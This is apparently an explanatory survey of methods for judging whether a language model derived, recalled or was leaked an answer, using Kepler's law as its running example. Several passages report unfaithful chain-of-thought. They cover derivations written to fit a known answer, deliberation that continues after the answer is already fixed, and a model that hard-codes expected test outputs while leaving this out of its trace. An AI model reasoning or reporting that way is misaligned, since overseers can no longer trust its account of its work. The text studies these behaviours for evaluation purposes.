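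A correct answer that doesn't follow from the written steps shows that those steps are not the full explanation. Suppose the model writes v²/r² instead of v²/r for the acceleration of an orbiting planet. The algebra then gives T² proportional to r², so a planet four times as far from the sun as Earth would take 4 years to orbit. If the model still concludes 8 years, which is the correct answer, it didn't get that from the lines it wrote. It may have remembered Kepler's third law, found it in the prompt, or done the correct algebra without writing it down.

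### Derivations written to fit an answer

Developers can train a model to start from an answer and write a derivation that ends there. *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a model trained this way to provide a known case of unfaithful reasoning. The training prompts stated the correct answer and asked for plausible reasoning to support it. The training data for an ordinary comparison model contained the same reasoning traces, so a reader could not have told from a training trace which model it was meant for.

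Some developers now hide their models' reasoning traces and return only an answer or a short summary, so anyone who wants to train another model on the reasoning has to reconstruct it. In *TraceForge*, Wang (2026) took 10,000 conversations with a Qwen model, removed the traces, and trained a generator to write them back from the question and the answer. Wang also trained a second model to tell real traces from generated ones, then trained the generator to produce traces that the second model would classify as real. GPT-6.1-SOL rated how likely each trace was to be genuine, and generated traces averaged 0.68, compared with 0.66 for real ones. The ratings come from one judge and don't measure whether the steps were correct, but they suggest that a trace's style doesn't show whether its writer already had the answer.

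Ordinary models can also settle on an answer before they finish writing. In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied nine models on seven reasoning benchmarks. After each step, they estimated the probability of the correct answer from the model's internal layers, and counted the model as committed once this passed 30%. This internal measure matched whether the answer had appeared in the trace on only 61.9% of steps. In 58% of the mismatches, the internal estimate had already stabilised while the model went on writing what looked like deliberation. The results were similar with thresholds up to 50%, which matters because 30% is barely above chance on a four-option question.

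Readers can still catch some of these cases. Angdembay and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini read 1,303 traces that people had labelled as faithful or unfaithful. Its AUC was 0.83 for traces with correct answers and 0.68 for traces with incorrect answers. But the people labelling the traces didn't know how each answer had been produced, so a flawless derivation written to fit an answer would probably have fooled them as well as the model.

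### Signs that favour recall

A trace can't show for certain how the model got the fact, but some features are more likely if the model remembered it. One is that the result's name or usual notation appears before any argument. If a trace begins with "by Kepler's third law", the model has recalled at least the name. Textbooks often write the law as T² ∝ a³, where a is half the length of an elliptical orbit, so an a in the trace is suspicious if the question mentioned only circles and called the distance r. But the model may have worked out the law silently and then recognised it, or learned the symbol from permitted pages about the shapes of orbits.

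Details from a particular source are stronger evidence of recall. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 programming tasks that the company considered almost impossible. The hidden tests for one Django task required a parameter called "edit_only", which the task description did not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its trace that the parameter was "maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2", referring to Django versions. It could hardly have inferred the version from the task, but the Django 4.1 release notes list the parameter.

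In a trace about Kepler's law, the year 1619 would be a similar detail, but it could mislead because the year may have survived in a permitted biography, and models sometimes invent details. The evaluator can then ask the model for more of the suspected source. OpenAI had GPT-5 question other models over 15 turns, and Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment verbatim from the original code. GPT-5 had seen the solutions, so another model had to check that its questions didn't reveal too much.

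A written derivation may also reveal that the model had the target in advance. For example, the model might write, "This gives r², but it should be r³, so there must be a mistake." *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) uses the term "pre-committed answer" for an answer fixed before the trace begins, and proposes looking for it in the model's internal activity before the model writes the first word. From the text alone, the evaluator can't tell whether the target came from memory or from the prompt.

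A model can also legitimately derive the form of the result from units before starting the algebra. Since k/r² is an acceleration, k must have units of distance cubed divided by time squared, so the only way to combine k and r into a squared time is r³/k.

### Signs that favour derivation

Dead ends are good evidence of derivation when they affect what comes later. Suppose the model first assumes that all planets move at the same speed, which makes T proportional to r. It then writes that weaker gravity means slower motion farther out, so T must grow faster than r. If it later rejects a formula because T doesn't grow faster than r, the failed attempt helped rule out a wrong answer.

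*Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) gives some support for this sign. In many traces, models made one or more confident wrong guesses before settling on an answer. After that, nearly all their guesses matched the final answer, and the remaining steps seemed to have no influence on it. A "wait, let me check" at that stage may be only a habit from training, and a reader can't see where the model settled. The evaluator should therefore ignore expressions of doubt and ask whether the later steps would make sense without the failed attempt.

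The other good sign that the model derived the fact is an intermediate result that it uses later. In the Kepler derivation, the model might find that v² = k/r and substitute this several lines later. But a textbook derivation contains the same result in the same place, so the model may have recalled the whole argument. An unusual route is better evidence, especially if it uses particular premises from the question, because fewer documents are likely to contain it.

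A derivation with no unnecessary steps does not show whether the model derived the fact or recalled it. In experiments by Puduppully and colleagues, the lack of unnecessary steps came largely from the training examples. A model trained on the shortest solutions wrote no unnecessary steps in 99.9% of its traces for problems with 15 operations, while a model trained on solutions that calculated everything in the problem avoided unnecessary steps in only 40% of its traces.

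Control facts can help an evaluator judge how much evidence a model's written derivations provide. If the model produces an equally smooth derivation of the year 1619, which can't be derived, then its derivation of Kepler's law is weak evidence that it worked the law out. The evaluator can also test whoever reads the traces by mixing in some from prompts that contained the answer, after deleting any mention that the answer was supplied. A reader who can't identify those traces shouldn't rely on the others to tell derivation from leakage.

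## Testing whether the written steps produced the answer

An evaluator can test whether a model used the steps it wrote by changing those steps and checking whether the answer changes too. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can do this by stopping the model partway, editing what it has written and letting it continue. Usually only the developer can do this with a closed model.

### Six ways to change a trace

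*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) proposed four of the standard edits and illustrated them with the problem of calculating 5!. The model writes that 5! is 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5, which is 120. The evaluator can cut the written steps off after the multiplication, change 120 to 100, reword the steps, or replace them all with dots, and then ask for the final answer. A model that answers 100 after the false step is relying on the written steps. The evaluator can also switch reasoning off, or show the model the steps without the question.

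For a trace that derives Kepler's third law and answers 8 years, each explanation predicts these results in the simplest case:

| Change | The model derived the law in its written steps | The model recalled the law | The prompt leaked the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch reasoning off | Success falls sharply | Little change | Little change |
| Cut the trace short | Success stays low until the decisive steps appear | Success is high from the start | Success is high from the start |
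| Insert an error | The answer follows the error, unless the model corrects it | The answer stays at 8 | The answer stays at 8 |
| Paraphrase the trace | No change | No change, unless the exact words prompted the memory | No change |
| Replace the trace with filler | Success falls sharply | Little change | Little change |
| Remove the question | The trace still leads to 8 | The trace leads to 8 if it states the law or brings it to mind | Success falls if the trace omits what the prompt revealed |

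The predictions for recall and leakage are almost the same, so these tests mainly show whether the answer depended on the written steps. Some evidence supports the general pattern. *Measuring and Improving the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, a summary of the 2023 experiments, reports that cutting the trace or adding mistakes changed answers most on logical reasoning problems and least on tests of stored knowledge. *Investigating Faithfulness in Large Audio Language Models* (2025) found that models that answer questions about sound often changed their answers after truncation, errors or filler, but hardly ever after a paraphrase.

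Answers also vary by chance, so the evaluator needs many samples with the unedited trace. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), which inserts hints into traces, uses 100 samples per question in each condition.

Switching reasoning off is the easiest test, but a model that still answers correctly may have worked the answer out silently. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* measured this by showing models only the first part of their own traces and asking for the answer at once. With no trace at all, a model with 32 billion parameters solved around 20% of English school maths problems on a single attempt. Since a trace may state the answer early, the researchers gave less weight to accuracy that came after the answer had appeared:

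LRS = ∫₀¹ a(r) (1 − g(r)) dr.

Here, r is the fraction of the trace that the model sees, a(r) is its accuracy, and g(r) is the share of its correct answers that the visible text already contains. For a model with 7 billion parameters, this latent reasoning score was 0.38 on the English school problems, and the area under a(r) alone was 0.52. So about three quarters of the accuracy didn't depend on seeing the answer in the text. On competition problems, the score was 0.03 and the area was 0.10, so the model rarely reached the answer before writing it.

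In the Kepler trace, the evaluator should look for the point where the success rate jumps. If it jumps once the trace contains the two formulas for acceleration and the planet's speed, but not yet the law, those steps probably contributed to the answer. If it jumps only when the trace states the law, the test doesn't show where that line came from. Cutting only the end of a trace can also mislead. One model trained with reinforcement learning often wrote the correct answer within the first 20% of its steps and then kept going, so removing the later steps would not change the answer even if the model had derived it at the start.

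Inserting an error seems more decisive. If the evaluator replaces v²/r with v²/r², the error that gives 4 years, a model that answers 4 is following the text. A model that answers 8 may have ignored the text or noticed the mistake. von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, tested nine open models on 600 maths problems that all of them could solve. They edited each model's correct traces in seven ways, at five points, and sampled eight continuations each time.

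The models nearly always recovered. After a false claim about multiplying by 9, for example, one wrote "Wait, no, that's not quite right" and returned to the problem. The two strongest models stayed above 99% accuracy even after five wrong steps interspersed with some of their own reasoning. An unchanged answer is therefore weak evidence that the trace had no effect. The evaluator can prevent a written correction by ending the trace right after the error and requiring an answer, or let the model continue and read how it corrects itself. The correction shows that the model is using the premises if the model objects that v²/r² isn't an acceleration, and that it already had the target if it objects that the exponent should be 3.

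On the maths problems, von Recum and colleagues found that paraphrasing the written steps lowered accuracy more consistently than any other edit. This happened because the rewriting removed expressions of doubt, which fell from about 15% of sentences to 7%, and the models continued in the same confident style. Three of them wrote about 60% less than before. A paraphrase meant to test whether the answer depends on exact wording, for instance because a textbook phrase triggers a memorised passage, therefore needs to keep the expressions of doubt. Otherwise, a drop in accuracy could be mistaken for evidence of memorised wording.

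Replacing a trace with filler removes its content but can preserve the extra computation. A model puts every token through a fixed number of layers, so more tokens before the answer allow more computation. Zaman and Srivastava replaced whole traces with a single "...", which removes both the content and most of the computation. Comparing short filler with long filler separates the effect of losing the content from the effect of losing the computation.

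None of these edits can distinguish a new derivation from a recited textbook proof, because the answer may depend on every written line in both cases.

### When a model needs a trace to remember

Reasoning can also help a model recall facts. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026), a study from Google Research and the Technion, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B, whose reasoning can be switched on or off. The models answered 1,000 questions from SimpleQA-Verified and 1,000 from EntityQuestions without searching the web. Most questions asked for a single fact, such as who wrote a certain book, so there was little to derive. The researchers sampled up to 100 answers per question with reasoning on and up to 100 with it off, and measured pass@k, the chance that at least one of k answers is correct.

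Reasoning raised pass@k for every model on both collections, and the gap often widened as k grew. The score nearly doubled in some cases, such as Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA-Verified. So reasoning brought out facts that the models almost never produced without it. Questions labelled as needing several steps or some reasoning didn't clearly benefit more than simple ones, but there were too few of them for a precise comparison.

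To find the cause, Gekhman and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's traces with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Compared with no reasoning, this raised accuracy on a single attempt from 20.6% to 26.2% on SimpleQA-Verified and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions. Using the sentence once helped less, so the extra length mattered. But on SimpleQA-Verified, results got worse beyond about 2,000 tokens of filler.

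Real traces scored 27.9% and 56.9% on nearly the same questions, so filler alone produced most of the improvement on a single attempt. Filler fell short of real traces over many attempts, where the content mattered more. The researchers extracted a short list of facts from each trace, removed any that repeated the question or linked it to the answer, and gave the list to the model with reasoning turned off. The list recovered most of the gain in pass@k and worked much better than filler of similar length.

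For example, without reasoning, the model named Jitari Malla as the tenth king of Nepal. When given a list of the earlier kings from its own reasoning trace, it correctly named Birendra. Such a list itself helps somewhat by ruling out wrong answers, and some lists still mentioned the right answer in another context. When the researchers removed every mention of the answer, the lists helped less, but still more than filler.

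A model may therefore have recalled an answer even if it gives that answer only with reasoning on. In the Kepler case, a trace that mentions Tycho Brahe's observations and Kepler's other two laws might lead the model to recall the third without any algebra, and even filler might do the same.

Errors in a trace can also affect recall. On EntityQuestions, traces led to the correct answer 71.1% of the time when all the checked facts were true and 32.2% of the time when at least one was false. Part of this difference arises because hard questions produce more false facts, but a smaller gap remained between traces for the same question. If inserting an error changes the answer, the model may have been using the trace to recall the fact rather than derive it.

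Control facts can help separate derivation from better recall. Suppose switching reasoning on raises success from 8% to 23% on derivable facts and from 4% to 7% on matched controls. If reasoning helps recall equally in both groups, better recall explains about 3 points of the 15-point gain and derivation explains the other 12. That assumption is doubtful because a law of physics has more related facts that could bring it to mind than a date does.

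### Measuring how information reaches the answer

Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, offer a more general account that doesn't need a special edit for each task. In faithful reasoning, they argue, the prompt P should affect the answer A through the chain of thought C. If information also passes directly from P to A, the trace is leaving something out. They set three conditions:

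- Sufficiency: the trace determines the answer, so H(A | C) is low. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is zero when only one answer is possible.
- Completeness: given the trace, the prompt reveals almost nothing more about the answer, so I(P; A | C) ≈ 0. I is mutual information, here the further reduction in uncertainty about A from knowing P.
- Necessity: changing the trace changes the answer.

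They estimate sufficiency by giving the trace to a separate reference model and measuring its uncertainty about the answer. For the other two conditions, they block parts of the tested model's attention, the mechanism that lets it use earlier tokens. Blocking the answer's direct access to the prompt gives the probabilities p(A | C), and blocking its access to the trace gives p(A | P). Two comparisons follow:

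direct effect = D(p(A | P, C) ‖ p(A | C)),

necessity = D(p(A | P, C) ‖ p(A | P)),

where D(p ‖ q) = Σ p(a) log(p(a)/q(a)) measures how far two sets of probabilities differ. A faithful trace should have a low direct effect and a high necessity. For example, suppose the model gives the answer "8 years" a probability of 95% with full access, but only 20% when it can't use the prompt directly. Treating all other answers as one, the direct effect is

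0.95 ln(0.95/0.20) + 0.05 ln(0.05/0.80) ≈ 1.34.

The value would be zero if the probability stayed at 95%. A large value suggests that the prompt contributed something missing from the trace, such as a revealing answer option.

Another pair of measures uses gradients. For each token t, let gₜ be how strongly a small change in the token's internal representation affects the model's error on the answer. Then

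gradient direct effect = Σ gₜ over the prompt / Σ gₜ over all tokens,

gradient necessity = Σ gₜ over the trace / Σ gₜ over all tokens.

To check the measures, the researchers compared two models on science questions where a hint had changed the answer. According to four judge models, Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint in 89.4% of its traces and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B in 54.3%. The entropy and gradient measures correctly ranked Qwen3-8B as more faithful. The necessity measure based on D reversed the order, and the corresponding direct effect became unreliable when a model was almost certain of its answer. This check is limited because a measure unrelated to faithfulness would rank two models correctly half the time.

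Jia and colleagues also changed how models learn from rewards, to discourage direct use of the prompt. In one experiment, models could pass a programming task's visible tests by storing the expected outputs in a table. After ordinary training, a model often did this but almost never mentioned the table in its trace. After training with three of the four modified methods, it still cheated but mentioned the table much more often. A developer could use such training to make leaks easier to spot, but an evaluator can't apply it to a finished model without changing what is being tested.

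Tests that use these measures on a withheld fact should also withhold it from the reference model. If the reference model has learned Kepler's law, it may answer 8 even from a vague trace about planets, and the trace will look sufficient when it isn't.

The account also leaves out the training data. Suppose the trace reads, "By Kepler's third law, T² is proportional to r³. 4³ is 64, and its square root is 8." This trace determines the answer, the prompt adds nothing further, and the model may well have used it. It meets all three conditions, even though the model plainly recalled the law. The measures can help detect leakage that bypasses the trace, but they can't detect that a step written in the trace was recalled.

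### Scoring each token for memorization

To test for recall, the evaluator can compare the trace with the training data. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning One Token at a Time*, do this for OLMo 2 13B, a model with an open and searchable corpus. For each token, they take the 20 candidates that the model considered most probable at that point and compare the probabilities with counts from the corpus:

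score = ρ(p(xᵢ | earlier text), f(xᵢ)), for i = 1 to 20.

The symbol ρ stands for Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree perfectly and near 0 when they are unrelated. The researchers calculate three versions of the score, which differ in what f(xᵢ) counts. In the local score, it counts how often candidate xᵢ follows the words immediately before it. In the mid-range score, it counts how often the candidate occurs together with influential words from the model's earlier output. The long-range score uses the most influential words in the question instead.

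In one example, the model had to count how often the fruit "pitanga" appeared in a list, and wrongly wrote "appearing 5 times". The local score for "5" was 0.81, and the long-range score was only 0.03. The phrase "appearing 5" is common in the corpus, so the model may have completed a familiar phrase instead of counting.

The researchers looked at the first wrong step in each failed solution and had GPT-4o mark the wrong tokens. The local score was the highest of the three for 67% of the wrong tokens in ordinary school maths problems and 47% in versions with unusual numbers. Across all tasks, the highest-scoring token in a wrong step was one of the wrong tokens 31% of the time, compared with 14% for a randomly chosen token.

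One of the three scores has to be the highest even if all of them are low, so an even split would give each about 33%. The 67% therefore doesn't mean that memorization caused two thirds of the errors. A high score also doesn't always point to an error, since correct steps scored higher than wrong ones in the ordinary problems. In the unusual versions, the wrong steps scored higher. Familiar patterns seem to help when a problem resembles the training data and to mislead the model when it doesn't.

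For a withheld fact, the counts alone are another search for exact wording. The correlation is harder to interpret. The word "cube" may often follow "the square of the period is proportional to the" in the corpus, but it is also the correct word, so a model that derived the law would give it a high probability too.

### Looking for recall and computation inside the model

If a model answers without writing any steps, there is no trace to edit, but interpretability researchers hope to tell whether it recalled or derived the answer by studying what happens inside the network. *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models* (2025) explains that if the two processes are clearly separate, disabling the parts of the network used for recall should damage recall and leave reasoning intact, and disabling the parts used for reasoning should do the opposite.

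A common tool is the probe, a small classifier trained to predict some property from a model's internal activity. But the review *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) points out that a probe can detect information the model never uses. Probes can also test for signs that a text was in the training data. *From Representation to Readout* (2026) notes that researchers don't yet know how these signs relate to the internal representations involved in memorised behaviour.

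Multi-hop questions, which require a model to combine several facts, provide a simpler test. To answer "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?", the model has to find Tesla's age, 86, and then the element with that number, radon. A correct answer with no written steps suggests silent reasoning, unless the model used a shortcut. For example, a model asked which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born might answer "United States" because it has often seen the country and the actor's name together. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues give this example and exclude questions of this kind.

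Testing with invented facts avoids this problem. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) reports that models including GPT-4o failed to combine two invented facts they had learned in fine-tuning, but could combine an invented fact with a real one.

Newer models do better. According to *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 60% of two-hop questions and 34% of three-hop questions without written steps. In *ImplicitHop*, Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026) tested open models on questions built from real facts, keeping only those for which the model knew every fact separately. With reasoning off, three large models answered 37–64% of two-hop questions but at most 12% of questions with four or more hops. When the prompt stated the facts under invented names, the models answered every two-hop question and at least 94% of the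 three-hop ones.

One reason for these failures, according to research reviewed in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026), is that a model may retrieve the intermediate fact but not use it in its later layers. The ability to combine two facts also seems to develop late in training. In *Physics of Language Models* (2026), models recalled single facts almost perfectly, but only the largest, with 8 billion parameters and a trillion training tokens, began to combine two.

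These results suggest that an open model that reliably states a withheld fact with reasoning off is unlikely to have derived it silently if the derivation requires four or more premises. Recall or leakage is a better explanation. This inference is weaker for the strongest closed models, and it fails if the model combined the premises during training, since the model then only has to retrieve the conclusion.

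*Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Verdun and Marks, 2026) provides the most detailed view of calculation that a model doesn't write out. The researchers gave DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 questions followed by meaningless filler, such as dots or a counting sequence. Filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy on systems of equations from 31% to 61%. The researchers then used the logit lens, which converts a model's internal state at a given layer into the tokens it would predict from that state.

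One task was to add the atomic numbers of two elements, such as tungsten (74) and carbon (6). In DeepSeek V3, the first number tended to appear early in the filler, the second later, and the sum in the last layers just before the answer. When the model got the sum wrong, the two numbers usually still appeared but the correct sum didn't, so the model had recalled the facts but failed to add them. For correct answers across all the tasks, a judge model given only the strongest decoded tokens identified the intermediate values 82–94% of the time.

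The researchers also checked whether the model used these values. In questions such as the age at which Mozart died plus 93, they replaced the internal states at the filler positions with those from a question that added the same number to a different fact. The other question's answer rose from about 96th to 11th place among the model's candidate outputs, and the model gave that answer in 13% of cases. Unlike a probe, this test shows that the stored information affects the output.

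The experiment also shows a weakness in measuring information flow by blocking attention. The internal states at a trace's tokens still depend on the prompt, so a leaked fact could pass through them to the answer without appearing in the text. The direct effect would then be low even though the trace omitted the leaked fact.

An evaluator could try the logit lens on Kepler's law by asking a model for the orbital time at four times the Earth's distance from the Sun, with filler in place of a trace. If the lens shows 64 (four cubed) before 8, and swapping in the internal states from a question about nine times the distance moves the answer towards 27, the model probably calculated the answer from the formula. If 64 doesn't appear, the model may still have calculated the answer, because the logit lens misses information that doesn't correspond to particular tokens. The method also needs full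 access to the model's internal states.

Even a clear result would show only that the model applied T² ∝ r³, not how it came to know that law. To find out whether the model derived the law, the evaluator would have to detect a step such as v² = k/r, which is an equation rather than a single number or word. Brauer and colleagues chose tasks whose intermediate values were easy to name, and they leave open how well their method works on other tasks.

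## Training comparison models with and without the documents

The most direct way to find out how a model became able to state Kepler's law is to retrain it, because the evaluator controls the new model's training data. In a counterfactual training run, the evaluator trains a second model the same way but without the documents that state the law, then asks both models the same question. If the runs differ in nothing else, those documents caused any difference in the answers. The released *Deep Ignorance* models provide such a pair for one area of biology, but for most other subjects the evaluator has to train the pair.

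### What one document contributes

*Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021) introduced a measure called counterfactual memorization. It is the difference in average accuracy on a text between models trained with that text and models trained without it.

Comparing one model trained with a document to one trained without it is unreliable, because training is partly random and chance differences between the two runs hide the effect of a single document. Training a separate pair for every document would also cost far too much. For each of three datasets, Zhang and colleagues instead trained 400 models with about 112 million parameters, each on a random quarter of roughly two million documents. Any given document was in the training data of about 100 models and missing from about 300, so the same 400 models provided a score for every document.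 When the researchers ranked the documents using separate groups of models, the rankings from small groups differed, but those from groups of about 100 were nearly the same.

*TRAP* (2026) shows that a single pair of models still gives an unbiased estimate if each document has an even chance of being included. "Unbiased" means the errors would cancel out over many such pairs. But the result for one document in one pair may be unreliable, so an evaluator who can train only one pair should rely on averages over many facts.

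### Why whole groups of documents have to go

The measure gives low scores to repeated text, even when a model predicts it well. In the news dataset, an unusual report in capital letters scored 0.65. An automatically generated article about stock options scored only 0.04, because the models trained without it were still trained on near-copies. *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity* (2025) reports that when a text had near-duplicates, its measured effect on how well a model predicts that same text fell to a third on average, and the rest was spread over the similar texts.

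Suppose ten pages state Kepler's law, and each model trains on a random quarter of all pages. A model that wasn't trained on a given one of these pages has only a 7.5% chance (0.75⁹) of having missed the other nine as well. More than nine in ten of the "without" models for that page will therefore have trained on another page that states the law.

Random selection still works if the evaluator includes or excludes all the documents that state a fact as one group. With 200 withheld facts and 20 models, the evaluator could toss a coin for each fact in each training run, so that each fact would be included in about ten runs and excluded from the rest. This design fails if one fact is a premise for another, so such facts don't belong in the same experiment.

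### A four-model design

Removing the statements of a fact shows whether the model needed them. If it still answers correctly, the evaluator also has to find out what it used instead. That takes four models, which cover every combination of keeping or removing the statements and keeping or removing the premises. Suppose their accuracies on questions about Kepler's law and similar facts are as follows:

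| | Premises kept | Premises removed |
|---|---|---|
| Statements kept | 80% | 72% |
| Statements removed | 30% | 6% |

Removing the statements but keeping the premises lowers accuracy from 80% to 30%, so the unfiltered model depended mostly on recall. Removing the premises as well lowers accuracy to 6%. This 24-point drop estimates what the premises contribute. It is four fifths of the 30%, which suggests that the model trained without the statements derived most of its correct answers. The last 6% could come from luck, documents that the searches missed, or another route to the answer, such as a table of planetary distances and orbital times.

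Removing only the premises lowers accuracy from 80% to 72%. The drop is small because a model that has read the law doesn't need to work it out, but an evaluator who ran only this comparison might conclude that the premises hardly matter. Removing only the statements lowers accuracy by 50 points, and removing both lowers it by 74, which is 16 more than the two separate drops combined. For at least 16% of the questions, then, either source was enough to produce the right answer.

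### Other explanations for the differences

The 24 points overstate how much the model derives if removing the premises also damages its general skill. Documents that explain acceleration in a circle also teach algebra and mechanics, and a model trained without them may do worse at physics problems in general. Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, controlled for this kind of damage. They continued training a 572-million-parameter English model on Persian text to find out whether facts it had learned in English would carry over. They removed the facts from the Persian text in several ways, the strictest of which deleted every sentence that mentioned the subject. For the control, they deleted a similar amount of text at random but kept every sentence that mentioned the subject or object of a test fact. Comparing each removal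 with the control separates the effect of losing facts from the effect of losing text.

For Kepler's law, the control could remove an equal amount of text about electric circuits, which involves similar algebra. The evaluator can also put the two acceleration formulas into the prompt for both filtered models. If the model trained without the premises then does as well as the one trained with them, its algebra is intact and it lacked only the premises.

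Missed documents are harder to deal with. In *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026), software meant to replace every name in a pretraining corpus missed 10 to 13% of them. Some descriptions, such as the 44th president of the world's most powerful country, also identify a person without a name. Oji and colleagues found that deleting only the sentences that mentioned both a fact's subject and its object left enough evidence for models to learn from.

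In the four-model design, missed documents can make recall look like derivation. Textbook chapters on circular motion often go on to state Kepler's law. If the search for statements of the law missed some of these chapters, removing the premises later deletes them too, and part of the drop from 30% to 6% is lost recall. A control fact that doesn't follow from the premises, such as the year 1619, can reveal this. If accuracy on the year also falls when the premises are removed, the removal probably deleted leftover statements of the law as well. This check works only if the control fact appears in the same kind of chapter.

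Accuracy also varies by chance between runs. Suppose it has a standard deviation of 5 points across runs that differ only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the documents. The difference between two single runs then has a standard deviation of 5√2, or about 7 points. A drop of 24 points is clearly larger than that, but a drop of 8 could easily be chance. Averaging four runs per condition would reduce the standard deviation of the difference to about 3.5 points.

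Average accuracy can change little even when many individual answers change. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained one small model on Wikipedia and another on a version without the sentences that supported the facts the first model had learned. They tested both on 3,221 facts, each stating a relation between two things, such as a country and its capital. Accuracy fell only from 20.5% to 17.3%, but the second model got 261 of the roughly 660 facts wrong that the first had answered correctly. It must also have gained about 160 others. The researchers attribute such gains to competition between answers. With "Warsaw" gone from the training text, for example, "Prague" can become the model's top answer for the capital of the Czech Republic. Because they trained only one model of each kind, some of the gains and losses may be chance.

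The filtered model still got about 400 of the removed facts right. That isn't evidence that it derived them, because the test gave a list of possible answers. A model could often guess a person's birthplace from their name, and the filter may have missed some spellings.

### Inferring a fact from scattered evidence

A model can also learn a fact that no training document states. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) tested this by giving five well-known cities code names, such as "City 50337" for Paris, and fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on about 5,000 records per city. Each record gave the distance or direction to a known city at least 2,000 kilometres away. One record put City 50337 at 16,900 kilometres from Sydney. A single distance only places a city somewhere on a large circle, so the model had to combine several records to identify it.

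The researchers then asked the models directly which city the code name stood for, with no records in the prompt and no written reasoning. The models answered correctly 56% of the time, averaged over the five cities and ten fine-tuned models. They could also use what they had inferred. When asked about typical food in the unnamed city, with dishes from neighbouring countries as the alternatives, they gave the right dish an average probability of 57%.

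By the definitions used here, the model derived the fact that City 50337 was Paris, with the distance records as the premises. The inference probably took place during training. When the researchers put up to 200 of the records into the prompt of an ordinary GPT-3.5 model, it couldn't identify the city, so the fine-tuned models are unlikely to have remembered the distances and worked out the answer when asked. No record stated the fact, so this isn't ordinary recall, and an evaluator who searched the training data for it would find nothing. The model also wrote no steps, so an evaluator who read the reasoning trace would see only the answer. Retraining without the distance records would show where the answer came from.

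The ability was unreliable in 2024, and the researchers built special datasets to bring it out. They thought models of the time were unlikely to make the more complex inferences that would matter for safety. But GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks they gave to both. In *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025), GPT-4o used descriptions of invented chatbots from its training data to infer which one had produced certain replies, while the smaller GPT-4o mini could not.

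Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, looked for the cause inside the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model. Fine-tuning often did little more than add a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the model's internal activity. Training such a vector on its own produced the same kind of inference. They suggest that the model already represents a concept such as Paris internally, and that training moves the code name towards that representation.

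If so, the model is matching new evidence to something it already knows, which is easier than working out something new. A filter that removed every trace of Paris would leave nothing to match, so the city experiment is weaker evidence about withheld facts than it appears. *Connecting the Dots* also tested a harder case, in which models learned unfamiliar functions, such as adding 883 to the input, from examples of inputs and outputs. But the models already knew how to add and had to find only the number to add.

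### Influence functions

An influence function estimates what would happen without a document, using a single finished model. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, give a general formula. Applied to a model's error on an answer, it becomes

increase in error after removing the document ≈ (1/N) qᵀ H⁻¹ g.

N is the number of training texts. The gradient g lists how the model's error on the document would change with each weight, and q lists the same for its error on the answer. If the two lists point in similar directions, training on the document also improved the answer, so removing the document should make the answer worse. H, the Hessian, describes how the error curves as the weights change. It corrects for large differences in how far each weight can change before the error rises much. For a model with 7 billion weights, H would have 7 billion rows and 7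 billion columns, so researchers approximate it.

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) applied the method to two models from Cohere, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. They gave each model 40 factual questions, such as the height of the tallest mountain, and 40 reasoning questions, which involved two-step arithmetic, the slope of a line through two points, or simple equations. For each question, they ranked 5 million pretraining documents by their influence on the model's response.

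The 500 most influential documents contained the answers to 55% of the factual questions for the smaller model and 30% for the larger one, whose questions were more obscure. For the reasoning questions, the figures were 7.4% and zero. The researchers found answers to individual steps of 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions in lower-ranked documents, so answers missing from the sample don't fully explain the low figures.

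The model also drew on more general material for the reasoning questions. A document that influenced the answer to one slope question tended to influence the answers to the others, even though the numbers differed. The answer to each factual question depended on a mostly different set of documents. Documents ranked highly for slope questions often contained a method, such as a short program that calculates the slope from any two points. Individual documents usually influenced reasoning answers less than factual ones, relative to the amount of information in the response.

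An evaluator could look for the same pattern with Kepler's law. If the most influential documents state the law, the model probably recalled it. If they show how to calculate a satellite's speed from the pull of gravity, the model more likely derived it. But the 5 million documents were only a sample of the pretraining data, and the sample may have missed more influential documents that contained the answers. Ruis and colleagues consider this unlikely for such simple arithmetic. The problem is more serious for a withheld fact, which may appear in only a few documents.

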